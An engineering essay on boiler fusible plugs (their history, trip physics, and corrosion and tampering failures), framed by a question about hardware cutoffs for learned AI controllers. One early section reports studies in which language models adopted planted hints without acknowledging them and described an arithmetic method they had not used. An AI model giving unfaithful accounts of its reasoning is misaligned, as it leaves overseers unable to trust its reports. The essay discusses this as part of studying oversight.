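# Fusible plugs and hardware shutdown beneath learned AI controllers

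## Low water in boilers and the problem of controllers nobody can read

A fusible plug is a threaded metal plug with a core of tin, lead or another metal that melts easily. Boilermakers screw it into the plate above the fire in a steam boiler, where water normally keeps it cool. When the water falls too low, the plate overheats, the core melts, and steam blows through the hole into the fire. The Science Museum Group, in *Three Fusible Plugs for preventing Boiler Explosions*, describes such plugs as an additional safety appliance. They are additional because they play no part in running the boiler and act only after the operator has let the water fall too low.

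Some industrial plants now run under controllers whose behaviour came from training, and language models carry out long computing tasks with little supervision. Their operators can measure what these systems do but can only partly explain why. It is an open question whether a simple physical cutoff could back up such a controller. Boilers offer two centuries of experience with physical cutoffs, though not with learned controllers.

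### The plate above the fire

A locomotive boiler is a long steel cylinder, mostly full of water, with a fire burning in a metal firebox at the back end. Hot gas from the fire flows through tubes that run the length of the cylinder, heats the water around them and leaves through the chimney. Engineers call this a fire-tube boiler. Water also fills a narrow space around the firebox walls and covers the firebox roof, a plate called the crown sheet. Steam pressure pushes the crown sheet down towards the fire, and rods called stays hold it up by tying it to the outer shell.

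Boiling uses up water, so the crew has to keep replacing it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the equipment for doing so in *Steam Locomotive Firebox Explosion on the Gettysburg Railroad near Gardners, Pennsylvania* (1996). An injector uses a jet of steam to force cold water into the boiler, and a feed pump sends in water that exhaust steam has already warmed. The crew reads the water level from the water glass, a vertical tube connected to the boiler at top and bottom, so that water should stand at the same height in the tube and the boiler. Three gauge cocks, which are taps at different heights, serve as a backup. If water runs out of an open tap, the level is at least that high. US rules at the time required both kinds of indicator and set their lowest reading at least three inches above the top of the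 crown sheet.

Those three inches matter because steel weakens when it overheats. The NTSB took its figures from a 1943 railway engineering journal. Firebox flames and gases run at between 1,500 and 2,500 °F, but a plate covered with water stays near the water's temperature, about 400 °F, because boiling carries the heat away as fast as it arrives. Steam removes heat much less effectively, so once the water drops below the plate, the metal heats up towards the temperature of the fire. Firebox steel gets slightly stronger up to about 500 °F and then weakens quickly, losing about 85 percent of its normal strength by 1,600 °F, while the load on it hardly changes. At 250 pounds per square inch, a typical working pressure for a large locomotive, each square foot of crown sheet carries 36,000 pounds. At some point the plate sags, pulls off its stays and tears.

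Most of the energy that the tear can release is stored in the boiler's water rather than in the steam already there. Under pressure, water can stay liquid at 400 °F, but at atmospheric pressure it boils at 212 °F, so when the plate opens the water is suddenly far too hot to remain liquid. Part of it turns to steam at once, which cools the rest. According to the steam tables, about a fifth of the water turns to steam in a boiler at 250 pounds per square inch, and the steam takes up some 1,500 to 2,000 times the space of the water it came from. In 1863 the British Astronomer Royal, George Airy, calculated that a cubic foot of boiler water at only 60 pounds per square inch had the destructive energy of a pound of gunpowder.

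### A crew that watched the wrong level

The accident that the NTSB was investigating shows how a boiler can run short of water even with people looking at the gauge. On 16 June 1995, locomotive 1278 was taking 310 passengers to dinner in Pennsylvania. A leaking valve on the feed line was spraying water on the rails and making the wheels slip, so the fireman shut off the feed pump at the foot of a climb. It stayed off for about ten minutes while the engine worked hard uphill. A second fireman took over near the top and turned the pump back on, but it was too late. The crown sheet bulged down by as much as a foot, and steam and burning coal came through the fire door into the cab. The engineer suffered third-degree burns over 65 percent of his body, and both firemen were seriously burned. No passengers were hurt.

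Both firemen testified that they had checked the water glass often, one of them about every five minutes, and that the level looked normal. They were probably telling the truth, because investigators found that hard scale had closed 75 to 85 percent of the passages between the glass and the boiler. Someone who knew what to look for could have spotted the blockage. On a climb, water runs to the back of the boiler, where the glass is, so the reading should have risen, but it stayed at half. The water in the glass was also bobbing by only half an inch to an inch, when the engineer considered four or five inches normal. But the crew had learned on the job, and neither fireman could show investigators how to test a water glass for blockage.

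The backups were also in poor condition. Scale had blocked the lowest gauge cock completely and the middle one halfway. The injector contained the wrong part and would have been hard to start. The feed pump's pressure gauge and its replacement had both failed, and the engineer had then done without one. The locomotive had two ways of reading the water level and two ways of adding water, but neglect had degraded most of them, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. The NTSB blamed the accident on the company's management, citing poor maintenance and training. Locomotive 1278 had no low-water alarm or fusible plug. The case can't show that a plug would have saved the crown sheet, but it does show that attentive operators can misjudge something as critical as the water level.

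### Greenwich, 1803

The plug goes back to Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer who built high-pressure steam engines. The leading firm, Boulton and Watt, sold low-pressure engines and thought his dangerous. One of his engines was pumping water at a building site in East Greenwich, near London. *Trevithick boiler explosion East Greenwich* (2024), a local historian's account, describes the engine's last week. On Sunday 4 September 1803 the cast-iron boiler overheated until it glowed red and some of its joints burnt out. The site kept using it. That Thursday the apprentice in charge went to catch eels and left the safety valve wedged shut. A labourer noticed the engine running too fast and stopped it, but he left the wedge in place. The fire kept making steam, which could no longer escape through either the engine or the valve. The boiler exploded, throwing a quarter-ton piece 125 yards and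 killing four men, one of whom died in hospital three days later.

Histories of the plug often report that Trevithick blamed this explosion on a fireman who had let the water run low, but the details only partly fit that story. The boiler was red-hot on the Sunday, which suggests a plate with no water behind it, but the explosion on the Thursday looks like the result of overpressure behind a jammed valve. When Trevithick wrote to a friend about the accident three weeks later, he promised a second safety valve and a mercury pressure gauge but did not mention a plug. The usual date of 1803 for the invention is therefore reasonable but not firmly established.

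The evidence for what Trevithick built is better. *Life of Richard Trevithick*, by his son Francis, reprints an early description of two precautions. One was to enclose the safety valve so that nobody could add weight to it. The other was a lead-filled hole in the boiler, placed at such a height that the boiler "could never boil dry without exposing the lead to be melted". Both took a decision away from the attendant. This was good engineering, and it also made business sense, since Trevithick's rivals were telling customers that high-pressure steam was too risky to leave to careless attendants. *The Times* had drawn a similar lesson from Greenwich, that engineers should build safety valves "so that common workmen cannot stop them at their pleasure".

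### Keeping a plant running and stopping it

Engineers distinguish control, which keeps a plant working well from minute to minute, from protection, which stops the plant when control has failed. A locomotive fireman controls the engine's boiler by adding coal before a hill, easing the feed on the flat and making small corrections all day. A fusible plug protects the boiler. It does nothing for years and then, if needed, takes one crude action that puts the engine out of service.

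In modern boilers automatic controllers have taken over much of the fireman's work. Modelon, a company that makes simulation software, describes a steam generator with three valves. One holds the water in the boiler drum at a set level, another holds the steam pressure and the last holds the steam temperature. Each has a proportional-integral controller, the workhorse of industry. For the water valve, let *e* be the set level minus the measured level. The controller then opens the valve by an amount

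*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t*

where *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ are fixed numbers that an engineer has tuned. The first term reacts to the present error and the second to the error that has built up over time. An engineer can read this rule in full and work out what it will do for any input. It still has the weakness of the Gettysburg crew. If the level sensor sticks at the set value, *e* is zero, the valve stays where it is, and the drum can boil dry while the controller does exactly what its designer intended.

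For that reason, protection needs its own way of sensing danger, and the choice of what to sense is critical. The trigger variable is the quantity that makes a device act, or trip, when it crosses a limit. A safety valve trips on pressure. On locomotive 1278, the pressure fell from about 230 to 175 pounds per square inch during the climb, as the crown sheet was coming out of the water, so even a safety valve in perfect order would have stayed shut throughout. The temperature of the plate did track the danger, and a fusible plug trips on that temperature.

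### Controllers that come from training

In the project, Modelon aimed to replace its three controllers with learned ones. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, on data or by trial and error, rather than from rules written by an engineer. Some already run large plants. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control equipment, announced that October that several of its learned controllers were directly running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses a chemical solution to strip corrosive gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system to keep the plant's safety functions. It defines this kind of AI as able to cope, to a certain extent, with situations it has not encountered before. This ability is a selling point, but it also means the controller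 will sometimes act in situations where nobody has checked its behaviour.

The other kind of learned controller relevant here is the language-model agent. A language model generates text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that repeatedly runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it as new text. An agent looking after a company's servers could read error logs, restart failed programs and move work between machines for hours without a person approving each step.

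An operator with a copy of the model can inspect every number in it, but there are too many for a person to read, and reading them would not be the same as understanding them. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) works through the arithmetic for a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. Even after heavy compression to 4 bits each, the parameters come to 28 billion bits, far more than a person could get through by reading day and night for a year.

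Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of a model produce which behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, devotes a chapter to their methods. The field has made progress, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' most advanced abilities, which is not enough for an operator on a night shift. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that looking inside a model cannot serve as an everyday means of explanation.

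Operators can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence against relying on it. In one experiment, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In another, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate of the sum with something like a lookup table, but when they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

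These are old models now, and other researchers have cautioned that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. Barez and colleagues still want people to use written reasoning for monitoring, but not as sufficient evidence of what the model computed. That seems right. Much like the water glass on locomotive 1278, written reasoning is useful and often correct, but it can look normal when it is wrong. The water glass is, if anything, easier to check, because a trained fireman can test it in a minute by opening and closing its valves in the right order. Barez and colleagues conclude that when a model reaches its answer by a hidden shortcut and the written steps are still coherent, only methods that look inside the model will reveal the shortcut.

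All this evidence concerns language models. A controller for one section of a gas plant is a different kind of program and may be easier to inspect, but the checks that Yokogawa reports tested how its controllers performed, which is also how most people judge a fireman. Trevithick's lead plug worked without anyone having to understand the attendant, because it melted at the same temperature whether he was careless, badly trained or absent. Can a cutoff with no access to a learned controller's reasoning protect against that controller's errors in the same way?

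## How a fusible plug trips

*An Investigation of Fusible Tin Boiler Plugs* (Burgess and Merica, 1915) describes the usual fusible plug as a brass or bronze casing filled from end to end with tin, with one end facing the fire and the other facing the water. Boilermakers set the plug about an inch above the level at which low water becomes dangerous, so falling water uncovers the plug a little before it uncovers the plate. The US Bureau of Standards, where Burgess and Merica worked, began studying the plugs after a steamship boiler exploded in 1914 with an unmelted plug in it. Most of the tin in that plug had turned to oxide.

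### From covered plug to open hole

A simple heat balance explains why the water makes so much difference. Take any spot on the crown sheet, or the plug in it. Furnace gas at temperature *T*₉ heats the metal from below, and water or steam at temperature *T*ᵥ cools it from above. Once the metal's own temperature *T* is steady, as much heat leaves as arrives:

*h*₉(*T*₉ − *T*) = *h*ᵥ(*T* − *T*ᵥ)

Here *h*₉ and *h*ᵥ are the heat transfer coefficients on the two sides, meaning the heat that crosses each square metre every second for each degree of temperature difference. Solving for *T* gives a weighted average of the two temperatures:

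*T* = (*h*₉*T*₉ + *h*ᵥ*T*ᵥ) / (*h*₉ + *h*ᵥ)

The metal's temperature is an average of the gas and water temperatures, weighted by their heat-transfer coefficients. Boiling water's coefficient is roughly a hundred times that of the gas, so the metal stays close to the water's temperature. As a rough example, with gas at 1,100 °C, water at 208 °C, and coefficients of 100 and 10,000 watts per square metre per degree, the metal settles at about 217 °C. If steam at 208 °C replaces the water, with a coefficient of perhaps 100, the same fire heats the metal toward about 650 °C (1,200 °F).

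In outline, a trip begins when the water falls until the top of the plug stands in steam. The core warms, and the tin, already soft, reaches its melting point of 231.9 °C (449 °F). Boiler pressure is pushing on it throughout. At 250 pounds per square inch (psi), the force on a core half an inch across is 49 pounds, which the tin can resist only while it is solid and gripping the casing. Once it loses its grip, the pressure blows it into the firebox and steam follows through the hole. The plug needs no power of its own because it uses the fire's heat and the boiler's pressure.

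The design's main advantage is that the plate's own temperature triggers it. The water level matters only because of its effect on the plate. Working out the plate's condition from a gauge reading takes several steps, and any of them can go wrong, as the blocked water glass on locomotive 1278 showed. A core screwed into the plate skips those steps because it heats up in the same place and for the same reason as the metal around it.

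The temperature of the plug's core follows the plate's closely but not perfectly. The plug projects slightly from the plate, so its core heats up sooner than the plate when the water is falling, which is useful. But each plug covers only one spot. According to the NTSB, the front of the crown sheet is usually the first part to overheat because it is the highest, so a plug further back could still be under water when the front is bare.

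### The margin below the melting point

The core has to stay solid in normal running, so its melting point must be higher than the temperature of the boiler's water. The margin between the two depends on the pressure, which sets the water's boiling point. For a plug of pure tin, which melts at 231.9 °C, the margin is 231.9 °C minus the boiling point listed in steam tables for that pressure.

| Pressure on the gauge (psi) | Boiling point of the water | Margin for pure tin |
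|---|---|---|
| 60 | 153 °C (307 °F) | 79 °C |
| 150 | 186 °C (366 °F) | 46 °C |
| 225 | 203 °C (397 °F) | 29 °C |
| 250 | 208 °C (406 °F) | 24 °C |
| 406 | 232 °C (449 °F) | none |

The tables use absolute pressure, which is the gauge reading plus the 14.7 psi of the atmosphere. (Burgess and Merica put the water at about 180 °C for 150 pounds, which fits absolute pressure.) The last row corresponds to 29 bar absolute, at which a tin plug would blow with the boiler full. Even well below that pressure, each increase in working pressure narrows the margin between normal running and a trip, so tin plugs are least suited to the boilers with the highest working pressures, which hold the hottest water.

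The margin is thinner than the table suggests, because the fire end of the core runs hotter than the water. In the calculation above, the metal was 9 °C hotter than the water, which uses up more than a third of the margin at 250 psi. Burgess and Merica sawed about 100 used plugs in half lengthwise and found 47 in which some of the tin at the fire end had melted away while the rest was still sound. They also describe tin as semiplastic between about 195 and 230 °C, and thought that boiler pressure had pushed in the water end of several plugs while the tin was in that state. Water reaches 195 °C at roughly 190 psi, so the core of a plug in a locomotive working at 250 psi is in that range whenever the boiler is at working pressure.

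Impurities reduce the margin further. Lead and zinc, the main contaminants that Burgess and Merica found, lower the melting point of tin. Of about 70 melting points they measured on new and used fillings, only 11 were within half a degree of pure tin's. The lowest was 220 °C, which at 250 psi would halve the margin to 12 °C.

The margin above the trip point is far larger than the one below it. Firebox steel starts to weaken at about 500 °F, some 50 °F above the melting point of tin, and keeps useful strength well above that. A designer can therefore choose a core that melts at a higher temperature, which widens the lower margin and narrows the upper one. The locomotive plugs that the NTSB describes used an alloy that softens or melts between 500 and 575 °F. At 250 psi, that leaves a margin of 52 to 94 °C below the trip point, and the steel has only just begun to weaken when the alloy gives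 way. Lead, Trevithick's choice, melts at 327 °C (621 °F) and would leave about 120 °C.

So the shrinking margin is a problem with tin rather than with fusible plugs in general. Burgess and Merica write that American inspectors preferred tin because it melts at a low temperature, resists corrosion and was easy to get pure, though their own findings made them doubt the choice. Purity matters for the trip because a pure metal melts at a single temperature. A sample with 8 percent lead solidified over a wide range.

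### Solid, cored and drop plugs

A solid plug can stop partway through tripping because the tin does not melt all at once. It opens first along a narrow channel, and steam and water rush through. At 250 psi, any water in the jet is at 208 °C or less, which is too cool to keep tin liquid. The water can therefore freeze the walls of the channel before the rest of the core melts, leaving a thin jet of steam that a crew may overlook. Burgess and Merica had two plugs that had evidently stopped this way, with water arresting them "in the very act of blowing out". Freezing is less likely when the water is closer to the melting point of tin. The water in a boiler at 150 psi is 46 °C below that point and would freeze the channel more readily than the water in a boiler at 250 psi.

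By the 1860s, inventors had designed the cored plug to make it harder for escaping steam to refreeze the alloy and block the hole again. A solid brass or bronze centre fills most of the hole, and a thick layer of fusible alloy solders it into the casing. Nothing escapes until the alloy is soft enough to release the centre, and then the whole bore opens at once. The drop plug in the NTSB's account works on the same principle. A ring of alloy holds a small brass plug inside the casing, and when the ring melts, the plug drops into the fire.

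Lovekin (1933), in *Fusible plug for steam boilers*, patented another way to get a sudden opening. His core is hollow, and in most versions it props up a thin sheet of copper or similar metal across the water end of the hole. The sheet is too weak to hold boiler pressure by itself, so it bursts as soon as the core collapses, and the pressure drives the core and the asbestos packing beneath it into the fire. The sheet and the packing also keep boiler water and furnace gas off the fusible metal, since contact with either can raise its melting point.

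A plug that opens fully is more noticeable, but it also puts the engine out of service. The NTSB notes that a locomotive with a blown plug has to go to a workshop for repair, and gives this as one reason railroads disagreed about fitting plugs. The repair makes a spurious trip expensive, so a railroad that fits plugs has some reason to prefer a core with a higher melting point.

### How long the crown sheet lasts

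A trip is useful only if it leaves time to act. The best measurements of that time come from *Tests of a Jacobs-Shupert Boiler in Comparison with a Radial-Stay Boiler* (1912). Goss, dean of engineering at the University of Illinois, fired two full-sized locomotive boilers and let the water run low until one of them exploded. The company that sold the Jacobs-Shupert boiler paid for the tests and commissioned and published the report, but it gave Goss a free hand in running the tests.

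Both boilers followed the general dimensions of a Santa Fe railroad standard and had a working pressure of 225 psi, but their fireboxes differed. The radial-stay boiler was the ordinary American type, in which the lower ends of the stays pass through the crown sheet into the fire, so they overheat along with the plate they support. The Jacobs-Shupert firebox had eleven arched sections instead of one large crown sheet. Rivets, all on the water side, joined the edges of each section to stiff plates running out to the shell. If the water fell, the middle of each arch would overheat most, away from the joints. The maker claimed that even if a section failed, it would blow out through a small hole and leave the rest standing.

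Goss set the boilers on concrete piers on a mill's waste tip in Coatesville, Pennsylvania. The boilers burned oil, so nobody had to stand nearby to shovel coal. The observers sheltered 200 feet away in a spare Jacobs-Shupert firebox, behind a bank of timber and earth, and read the gauges through telescopes. At the start, each boiler was to evaporate about 30,000 pounds of water an hour. Railway Wonders of the World's *A Safety Locomotive Boiler* equates this to hauling a fully loaded express at 60 miles an hour on level track.

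The radial-stay boiler exploded after 23 minutes, when the water was 14½ inches below the top of the crown sheet. A large part of the sheet, starting at the very front, bulged downwards and pulled away from 188 stays. The sheet did not crack, but steam and water escaped through the stay holes, which had a combined area of about 186 square inches. The force shifted the 40-ton boiler and threw debris more than a hundred feet. The pressure at the end was 228 psi, almost exactly normal, so a crew would have seen no sign of trouble on the pressure gauge.

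Railway Wonders of the World describes the 23 minutes as time without feed water, but Goss's log shows a minute of feed in each of the first two five-minute intervals, so the boiler ran for only 13 to 17 minutes after the last water went in. By one later estimate from the test data, the water dropped below the crown sheet about 14 minutes before the failure, which means it fell roughly an inch a minute. A contributor to the railway-preservation forum thread *Leidenfrost's Phenomenon* (2022), reviewing the evidence from another explosion, gives a slower fall of about six inches in ten minutes.

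These rates give a rough timetable for a hard-working locomotive. Once the water drops out of sight in the glass, three inches above the crown sheet, the sheet will be bare in three to five minutes. A plug that projects an inch above the sheet is exposed a minute or two earlier. The crown sheet then lasts perhaps another quarter of an hour. Neither Goss nor Burgess and Merica timed how long a core takes to melt, so it is uncertain how much of that quarter of an hour the crew has left after the plug melts, but it is probably several minutes.

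The time could easily be shorter. Goss pointed out that his radial-stay firebox was new, free of scale and unstrained by service, which gave it every advantage over the average firebox on the road. It also stood still on level ground. On a moving engine the water surges back and forth, and cresting a hill can uncover the front of the crown sheet in moments. A lightly fired boiler would last longer. With only one boiler of each kind, about all the test can support is that the time is measured in minutes rather than seconds or hours.

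The Jacobs-Shupert boiler lasted 55 minutes, until it was making too little steam to keep up the draught for its own fire. By then 78 percent of its water had gone and the pressure had fallen to 50 psi. The article in Railway Wonders of the World puts the final water level at 25½ inches below the crown, the lowest level the glass could show, or possibly lower. According to Goss, the water dropped below the glass after about 35 minutes and probably finished 35 inches down. Heat had turned the upper firebox blue and scaly, and his drawings show that the sections had changed shape, but inspectors found only one leak. Goss thought the boiler appeared ready for service.

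A plug is meant to alert someone before the plate fails, while the Jacobs-Shupert design lets the plate get hot without failing. On this evidence, tolerating the heat gave far more time than any improvement to the plug could have, though the industry did not widely adopt the design. Locomotive 1278, built 36 years later, had a radial-stay boiler with a more modest precaution of the same sort. Its front five rows of stays had plain threads, and behind them plain rows alternated with button-headed ones, so that an overheated plate would come off in stages. The NTSB noted that such a failure is still sudden and explosive.

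### What the escaping steam does

Writers on steam locomotives disagree about what happens after the plug opens. The NTSB says the steam sprays the fire, attracts the crew's attention and relieves the pressure. It adds that the discharge may last long enough to prevent an explosion or permanent damage, depending on the number and location of the plugs. A hobbyist in the forum thread *steam engineer* goes further, saying that the steam and water put the fire out. The opposing view is that the hole is too small to lower the pressure much, that too little water comes through to damp the fire, and that the plug is really an alarm.

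Napier's rule, a standard approximation for steam escaping from a boiler, gives the flow in pounds per second as *pA*/70, where *p* is the absolute pressure in psi and *A* is the area of the hole in square inches. A plug with a half-inch bore has an opening of 0.196 square inches. At 225 psi gauge (240 absolute), it passes 0.67 pounds of steam a second, or about 2,400 pounds an hour. Goss's boilers were making some 30,000 pounds an hour when their tests began, so one plug would release 8 percent of the steam, and it would take about a dozen to release steam as fast as the boiler made it. In the radial-stay test, all three safety valves were blowing throughout, and the crown sheet still failed at close to full pressure.

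The steam's effect on the fire is no larger. Heating 0.67 pounds of steam a second to furnace temperature would absorb around 6 percent of the heat that was going into the boiler's water. A jet of water would carry out more mass, but the plug opens because the water has dropped below it, so most of what comes out is steam.

The sceptics are therefore right about a single plug on a locomotive working hard, and the NTSB's account depends mostly on its proviso about number and placement. An engine standing in a yard with a low fire may make less steam than a half-inch hole can pass, in which case the pressure would fall and take some of the load off the plate. But protection matters most under a hard fire, when the water drops fastest.

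A fusible plug's alarm works only if somebody notices it. On 7 March 1948, the crown sheet of *Princess Alexandra*, a British express locomotive, failed on a passenger train from Glasgow to London. Both water gauges were defective. Investigators established that one or both of the fusible plugs had melted as designed on a journey earlier that day. The crew had noticed nothing because the strong draught carried the steam away from the cab, and the engine had kept running with a hole in its firebox.

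For a long time, engineers gave conflicting advice about what a crew should do after noticing a blown plug. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia heated a small boiler with too little water in it and then added more. The pressure jumped and shattered the observation window, and the experimenters concluded that pumping water onto a red-hot plate would cause the explosion the crew was trying to prevent. Later experiments by the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which certified and insured boilers, found that cold water made the pressure fall and that a copper firebox plate holds too little heat to raise the pressure of a whole boiler. A British railway inspector relied on those results in 1907 when he investigated a locomotive explosion in Wales, and from then on the accepted response to a blown plug was to get water into the boiler.

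## How fusible plugs fail

On 11 May 1914, a boiler explosion on the steamship *Jefferson* killed several people and led the Bureau of Standards to study fusible plugs. The water had run low and the boiler plates had overheated, but the plug had not melted. Although it looked sound from the outside, Burgess and Merica found only traces of tin inside, in a dirty, greenish-white mass that was largely tin oxide. The oxide melted only above 1,600 °C, so the boiler's steel would have melted first.

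A dead fusible plug behaves just like a good one until the water runs low, so running the boiler normally doesn't reveal the fault. Engineers look for hidden faults like this with a proof test, a periodic check that a protective device still works. An inspector can test a safety valve by raising the pressure until it lifts, and the valve then closes and goes back into service. The only complete proof test of a fusible plug is to melt it, after which the owner has to replace it.

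### A hundred used plugs

The Bureau asked for more plugs from the Steamboat Inspection Service, the federal agency that inspected merchant ships and had about 11,850 boilers with plugs under its care. It received 1,050, made by 105 firms. About 950 were new, and the others had mostly spent between 4 and 12 months in a boiler. Burgess and Merica found no oxide in the new fillings, so the decay must have happened in service. The used plugs were in very mixed condition:

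| Condition of the filling | Plugs | Of these, dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently unchanged | 22 | 0 |
| Partly melted away at the fire end | 47 | 0 |
| Swollen and protruding from the casing | 11 | 0 |
| Corroded or pressed in at the water end | 7 | 0 |
| Network of oxide spreading from the water end | 4 | 2 |
| Solid crust at the fire end | 10 | 5 |
| Stopped by water while blowing out | 2 | 0 |

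Burgess and Merica called a plug dangerous if the oxide or crust would probably have held the boiler's pressure even after the remaining tin had melted. Seven of about a hundred plugs were dangerous by this definition after at most a year in service. Because the sample was so small, chance alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent. The sample also wasn't random, because it consisted of plugs that inspectors had removed, some for leaking. The share of dangerous plugs doesn't measure the risk of explosion, because most boilers never run short of water.

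### What zinc does to tin

Burgess and Merica identified zinc as the cause of the network of oxide, the kind of decay that had ruined the *Jefferson*'s plug. All four plugs in the sample with this decay contained zinc, and so did the *Jefferson*'s. The four had served on different ships, but all five came from the same manufacturer.

Molten tin and zinc mix freely, but solid tin can hold very little zinc, probably less than 0.2 percent. When a filling with more than that solidifies, the excess zinc separates into fine crystals scattered through the tin. Long heating at boiler temperature lets the crystals merge until they form an envelope around each grain of tin. Boiler water corrodes zinc more readily than tin, so it penetrates along these envelopes, leaving the filling honeycombed, and then corrodes the tin from the inside. The resulting oxide stays where it forms and eventually makes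 a connected skeleton strong enough to hold the boiler's pressure.

Higher pressure makes this worse. At 197 °C, which Burgess and Merica equate to about 205 psi, the boundary between the zinc and the tin begins to melt. Boiler pressure then pushes the molten metal towards the fire end and opens channels for the water behind it.

Several other plugs also contained zinc, yet had stayed sound for between 3 and 12 months. Burgess and Merica thought this was partly due to gentler water and lower pressures, but mainly due to lead. Most manufacturers' impure tin contained both zinc and lead, and lead seems to stop the zinc from forming its envelopes. The maker of the five bad plugs happened to buy tin with zinc but no lead.

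To test the idea, the Bureau heated plugs in water at 180 to 195 °C in a copper autoclave, a sealed vessel that holds pressure. Only three of 60 new commercial plugs changed after 140 or 195 hours. All three contained lead, came from one firm, and ended up distorted and covered in spongy eruptions. The Bureau then cast its own plugs with known amounts of zinc and lead and heated them for about 500 hours. Pure tin suffered only slight surface oxidation. Plugs with half a percent or more of either impurity had usually cracked, and in the one with 10 percent zinc a pyramid of metal had broken loose and risen several millimetres. Every plug with zinc and no lead developed the network structure, which was much less developed in plugs with both metals.

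This is good evidence that zinc starts the process, because the Bureau varied the composition and kept the conditions the same. It is weaker evidence about how long a plug lasts in a ship, because an autoclave surrounds the plug with water at one temperature, while a working plug has a fire at one end and the boiler's pressure on the other.

Zinc also accounts for only two of the seven dangerous plugs. The other five had a solid crust at the fire end, which Burgess and Merica found "more puzzling". They detected sulphates in some of these crusts, a sign that sulphurous gas from the coal fire had reached the tin. The gas could get in because fillings work loose. Tin expands more than bronze when heated, and it also changes volume slightly at about 160 °C, so every warming and cooling shifts the filling a little in its casing. Burgess and Merica expected purer tin to prevent the crust as well,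 since nearly all the crusted plugs were impure. But many of the sound plugs were impure too, so the evidence that purity would prevent the crust was much weaker than the evidence that it would prevent the network.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose boiler code most states eventually adopted as law, had just published a standard that required only that the tin melt between 400 and 500 °F. The Bureau wrote that "manifestly such a specification is worthless," because by its reckoning tin with 65 percent lead or 15 percent zinc would have passed.

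### Fifteen years of purity rules

The Steamboat Inspection Service already had a purity rule, but it had lacked a way to check compliance. Since 1888 it had required Banka tin, which is naturally very pure, and manufacturers had to swear that they used it. Burgess and Merica analysed 35 fillings, most of which they had picked for their low melting points, and only six were high-grade tin of any kind.

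The Service acted within six weeks of the *Jefferson* explosion. Manufacturers had to refill all plugs in stock and send in a sample from every batch of 20. Shipowners had to replace plugs after four months of service. The old rule had only required inspectors to check at each annual inspection that the plugs were in good condition. By early 1915 the Service had extended the replacement interval to six months. It was also proposing to replace the Banka requirement, which was sometimes impossible to meet, with a chemical standard of at least 99.7 percent tin and no more than 0.1 percent each of lead and zinc.

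Testing helped. *Tin Fusible Boiler-Plug Manufacture And Testing* (Gurevich, 1919) reported on some 1,500 plugs from about 100 makers. Quality had improved, and several makers produced satisfactory plugs with every pouring, but others still did not. In a history of plug rules for the magazine Farm Collector, the Ohio steam enthusiast Bruce Babcock lists the reasons a 1920 Bureau investigation gave for bad plugs. A foundry could spoil pure tin by overheating it or by melting it in a pot that had once held lead or zinc. Some makers used brass casings, which contain zinc, and others left the filling loose.

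In 1925 a boiler explosion on the steamer *Mackinac* in Narragansett Bay killed 55 people. According to US Deadly Events' *Steamer Mackinac Boiler Explosion, Narragansett Bay, RI*, the owners' general manager blamed a large pipe or "mud drum" under the boiler, so it is unclear whether the plugs contributed. The explosion still led to another Bureau study, Freeman, Scherrer and Rosenberg's *Reliability of fusible tin boiler plugs in service* (1930). According to Babcock, they concluded that 10 percent of the plugs then in service could not be expected to work when needed, although the plugs had been in use for less than a year and a half. They focused on boiler water that leaked between the tin and the casing and left chemicals behind.

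The Bureau found about 7 percent dead plugs in 1915 and about 10 percent in 1930, after years of tighter rules. The two figures come from different samples, and the first is too imprecise to show that the problem got worse, but there is no sign of a large improvement. Most likely, purer tin prevented the network of oxide but not the leaks, since a pure filling can work loose as easily as an impure one. The Service apparently reached a similar conclusion. After the 1930 study it added a test for loose fillings and relaxed the overall purity requirement to 99.3 percent, while keeping the limits on lead and zinc.

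ASME moved more slowly. It limited lead in 1937 and narrowed the permitted melting range to 445–450 °F in 1940, but by 2001 it still had no specific limit on zinc. The narrow range would exclude badly contaminated tin. It would probably not exclude tin with 0.3 percent zinc, the lowest amount the Bureau had measured in a plug with the network, because so little zinc lowers the melting point by only a degree or two Celsius.

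### Plaster, solder and cast iron

Crews can tamper with a fusible plug when the boiler is cold, although the NTSB says that they cannot tamper with plugs as they can with low-water alarms, whose warning whistles some crews muffled. The NTSB's claim is true only while the boiler is working, because the plug is in the roof of a furnace.

One of the seven dangerous plugs in the 1915 sample had a crust that was about 96 percent plaster of Paris. Burgess and Merica inferred that the plug had started to leak and that somebody had stopped the leak from the fire side. They found calcium sulphate, the main ingredient of plaster, in three more of the seven. If all four deposits came from repairs like this, people had disabled more of the dangerous plugs than corrosion had. The inference is less secure for the other three because calcium sulphate is also common in boiler scale. Burgess and Merica ruled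 out the boiler water as its source on the grounds that water could not reach the fire end, but it can if the plug leaks.

Whoever used the plaster probably meant no harm. A leaking plug is a nuisance, and replacing it means putting out the fire and letting the boiler cool. Commercial Motor, a trade magazine for steam-wagon drivers, showed the same practical attitude. In *Fusible Plugs and Boiler Tubes*, it gave its extra prize money to a reader whose letter included a hint on the best way to cover up a corroded plug hole.

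Owners also refilled plugs with whatever they had. Some old handbooks for farm engines recommended babbitt, a bearing alloy. An article in Farm Collector gives melting points of 650 to 725 °F for various babbitts, against about 450 °F for tin, and calculates that steel loses 18 to 30 percent of its strength between those temperatures. A plug filled with babbitt could still trip, but only once the crown sheet was considerably weaker.

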